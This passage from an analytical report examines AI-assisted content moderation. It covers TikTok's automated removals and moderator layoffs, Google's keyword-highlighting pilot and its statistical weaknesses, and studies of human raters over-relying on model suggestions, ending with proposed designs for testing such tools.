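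TikTok's automatic removals correspond to rapid escalation, although its figures don't separate language models from older classifiers. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Drecksler's *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). For the previous half-year, Social Media Today quotes TikTok as saying that 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". At that rate, about 2.3 million of the automated removals in the first half of 2026 would be mistakes. The figures don't show how many violations the software missed.

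Thomas and colleagues wanted pre-filtering to free raters for the cases that need them and to increase the total amount of content reviewed. TikTok has instead cut its moderation staff for the EU to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, 41% fewer than in October 2024. More cuts followed in Asia and Europe, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). TikTok then announced that it would close its Nashville office and lay off 250 people, including moderation staff, as Hutchinson reports in *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees* (2026).

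AI does not account for all of the lost jobs. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that the two companies are also moving some of the work elsewhere as they lay off hundreds of people in Ireland and Spain. In Dublin, TikTok planned 320 new posts alongside its redundancies, for a net loss of about 300 (The Irish Times, *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin*, 2026). By November, dismissed moderators were contesting the cuts (Elton, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, 2026).

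## Helping human raters reach better verdicts

Pre-filtering and escalation still leave many comments for people to judge. Google ran a second live pilot to test the assistance pattern, in which the model helps the rater decide.

### The keyword pilot

Thomas and colleagues had the model return the keywords behind its verdict, and the review tool highlighted those words in the item. Raters who chose to take part worked with the highlights for two weeks. The team compared more than 500 items from that period with more than 500 that the same raters had judged in the two weeks before. According to Google's existing quality checks, recall rose by 9 percentage points and precision by 11. Review time did not change significantly.

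Precision and recall both rose, which is encouraging. If the highlights had only made raters more willing to flag content, recall would have risen, but precision would probably have fallen.

Comparing raters with themselves removes differences in skill between people, but not differences between the two two-week periods. The items were not the same, so an easier batch in the second period would have improved the results. Raters may also have taken more care because they knew they were testing a new tool, and volunteers may have benefited more from it than their colleagues would. Google had no control group working without highlights during the same two weeks.

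Thomas and colleagues don't report the starting levels, how many raters took part, or whether the people who checked the verdicts saw the highlights. If the checkers did see them, the model could have swayed checkers and raters towards the same answers. Measured recall and precision would then rise even if the verdicts were no better.

The statistics raise another question. Both gains have a p-value below 0.001, which means that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand times. Recall depends only on the violative items. At the queue's base rate of about 10%, 500 items would include only about 50 of them. For two samples with *n* violative items each, a rise in recall of *d* and an average recall of *m*, a simple test uses

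*z* = *d* / √(2*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*),

and a p-value below 0.001 requires a *z* above 3.29. With 50 violative items in each period, a rise from 80% to 89% gives a *z* of 1.2 and a p-value of about 0.2. Even a rise from 91% to 100%, the most favourable case, gives only about 0.03. To get below 0.001, the team would have needed roughly 350 violative items per period in the first case and 115 in the second.

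The sample may therefore have contained a much larger share of violations than the queue, or "500+" may mean several thousand items. The team may also have used a different test, such as one that counts several ratings of the same item. Thomas and colleagues don't say which. If violations were over-represented, the precision figures would not apply to the live queue. The pilot is a good reason to run a larger trial, but its figures are weak evidence of how much highlighting would help elsewhere.

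### When raters follow the model too closely

Thomas and colleagues warn that assistance could bias raters towards agreeing with the model. A rater who over-relies on it may accept a wrong suggestion. Their results can't show whether this happened, because they don't separate the items the model judged correctly from those it misjudged.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how strongly GPT-4's suggestions can influence people. They paid 410 crowdworkers to label quotes from community discussions with themes from a fixed list. In the main experiment, the quotes came from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. The labels that a majority of workers chose without help overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. When workers saw GPT-4's suggestions, the overlap rose to between 81% and 87%. Unaided workers applied the theme "basing decisions on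 data" to 4 quotes, while those who saw suggestions applied it to 19.

The suggestions made workers more confident but no faster. Workers took 54 seconds per quote without help and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's labels, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about how useful the suggestions were.

Schroeder and colleagues then used both sets of human labels to grade GPT-4. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against unaided workers' labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. A platform that puts assisted verdicts into its test set would overestimate its model in the same way. Validation would also be less reliable, because a rater who has already seen the model's answer is less likely to disagree with it.

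The effect on raters depends on what the model shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. They built a model that checked the same sentences by searching the web. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that gave the same verdict as its confidence. When confidence was 62% or lower, they used the majority verdict of several raters instead of the model's.

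| Who decides | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences | Accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Raters alone | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Model, with uncertain sentences sent to unaided raters | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| Model, with uncertain sentences sent to raters who see its evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

Routing worked because the raters did better than the model on the sentences it was unsure about, although they did worse overall.

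Jain and colleagues tried nine ways of helping raters with the uncertain sentences. Only showing raters the model's search results and quotations from web pages, without its reasoning or verdict, significantly improved their overall accuracy. When the model was right, this evidence raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the model was wrong, they did about as well as without help. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict brought accuracy to about 85% when the model was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing just the verdict and a confidence score also caused over-reliance, even though the screen warned raters that the suggested rating could be incorrect.

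Evidence no longer made a significant difference once raters had gained practice. In a later round with the same pool of workers, unaided individuals were 82.7% accurate on all sentences, up from 75.1%. Showing the model's full output with its confidence now lowered accuracy on the uncertain sentences. Practice may also explain part of the gain in the table, because the team collected the evidence-assisted ratings after the unaided ones. In the later round, routing to unaided raters reached 90.3%, about halfway between 89.3% and 91.3%.

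Other experiments used tasks closer to moderation. In *BiasX* (2023), participants judged posts using explanations of the prejudice each post implied. On the hardest toxic posts, only 60% of the model's explanations were accurate. Participants who read the model's explanations judged these posts correctly 56.4% of the time, 7.7 percentage points less than those who read experts' explanations.

Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, showed 232 crowdworkers one demographic group of annotators' verdict on whether conversations with chatbots were toxic, then asked the workers to judge for themselves. The workers agreed with the majority of all annotators 49.8% of the time. Adding a model's prediction did not help, but pointing out cues that the group tended to miss raised agreement to 60.9%.

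Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked 450 members of the public to choose which German law a post broke. An AI gave some of them one suggested law with a reason, and gave others arguments for and against several laws. When the AI favoured the wrong law, 46% of those with a single suggestion still chose correctly, compared with 74% of those who saw both sides. When the AI was right, the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly, but reading both sides took longer, with a median of 236 seconds instead of 204.

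### Evidence from professional moderators

Experience may not be enough to keep trained moderators from being swayed by a model. They should be harder to sway than crowdworkers, because they know the policy and apply it every day. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that specialists might behave differently, and the themes in their study were so open to interpretation that unaided workers often disagreed. But in the study by Jain and colleagues, the model's full output did the most damage after raters had become more skilled.

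Evidence in fact-checking is also different because a web page gives the rater new information. Highlighted keywords are already in the comment, and the model picked them to explain its verdict. In moderation, earlier messages in the conversation or a note explaining a code such as 88 would be closer to the evidence a web page provides.

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 posts, a third without help, a third with the text of the rule the post was thought to break, and a third with coloured tags that marked, for example, the group under attack and the words that dehumanised it. The researchers varied the order of the three conditions.

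Moderators took an average of 18.1 seconds per post. The tags saved 1.3 seconds, or 7.4%, while the text of the rule saved no time. Most moderators said they looked at the rule only when in doubt, and 84% preferred the tags. Nine became significantly faster with tags and three became slower. The three who became slower had all started with the tags, before they were used to the posts.

Neither kind of help changed accuracy significantly, even on posts with a wrong explanation. This is the best sign so far that experienced moderators can ignore bad advice. However, the tags came from an existing dataset, with errors added so that 80% of posts had a correct explanation, while the best model available for producing such tags had an F1 score of only 53%. Nine posts in ten were hateful, the reverse of the proportion in Google's queue of user reports. Calabrese and colleagues also treated crowdworkers'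 labels as the right answers, so a moderator who correctly disagreed with a label would have been marked wrong.

Snapchat's moderators became faster but no more accurate, while Google's gained accuracy but not speed. Sample size may explain the difference in speed. Each condition at Snapchat covered about 20,000 verdicts, enough to detect a saving of about a second. Google had only 500 items and could easily have missed a saving that small. The difference in accuracy is harder to explain. Google's highlights may have been more useful, or weaknesses in its before-and-after comparison may account for the gain.

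### Raters' wellbeing

Thomas and colleagues did not measure raters' wellbeing, but Kelley and Thomas later took up the subject with other researchers. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports on five workshops held with 43 experts on online harms between March 2024 and January 2025. The researchers recorded what these experts expected and did not measure any effect on moderators.

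Participants thought AI could spare moderators the most traumatic material by handling the first round of detection and sorting. One hoped it would do the "grunt work" and leave people more time for decisions with larger consequences. But a participant who used to want automation to handle 95% of the easy cases now saw value in having people review them, because banning an obvious offender is satisfying and simple cases help moderation teams learn and reinforce where the limits are.

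Another participant feared that dividing the work between AI and people would mislead managers. If AI handles the obvious hate speech, moderators review the coded language that can look harmless to an outsider. An executive might then conclude that the cheaper system does the important work and fire the moderators.

Unlike pre-filtering and escalation, highlighting doesn't change which items raters see. It might let a rater review a long abusive post more quickly, or it might draw attention to the most upsetting words. Google and Snapchat measured neither effect.

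### What to show, when, and how to measure the effect

This evidence suggests that the tool should show raters material they can check themselves and leave out the model's verdict and confidence. For most comments, this could be a highlighted passage tagged with the relevant part of the policy. For an ambiguous comment, the surrounding conversation or the meaning of a coded term is probably more useful. Kath and colleagues also describe models that summarise long threads and video transcripts and draft explanations of decisions. A summary can omit the line that matters, so the rater needs easy access to the original. A draft explanation reveals the model's verdict, so the tool should produce it only after the rater has decided.

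Highlights can appear immediately on routine items, where saving a second is worthwhile. Raters should give a verdict on items meant for the test set or for validation before seeing any help. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking for an initial decision reduced over-reliance, so the same order may help with difficult cases. Reading arguments for and against a violation takes too long for a moderator who spends 18 seconds on a post, but it could be worth the time in appeals.

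To measure the effect of highlights, a platform should randomly choose which items get them, so that each rater works with and without them during the same period. Experienced reviewers should then judge a sample without seeing the highlights or the first verdict. Each group needs about 250 violative items for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recall from 80% to 89% at the usual 5% significance level. If 10% of reported items are violative, that means about 2,500 reports per group.

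The platform should report recall, precision and review time, and compare raters' accuracy separately on items the model got right and items it got wrong. Overall accuracy could improve even if raters relied far too much on the model. The platform should repeat the test after a few months, since help that benefits new raters may hinder experienced ones. Each time, it should also ask raters how the work affects them. It could mix the sample of pre-filtered items that people need to check into the ordinary queue unmarked, which would also give raters some easy cases.
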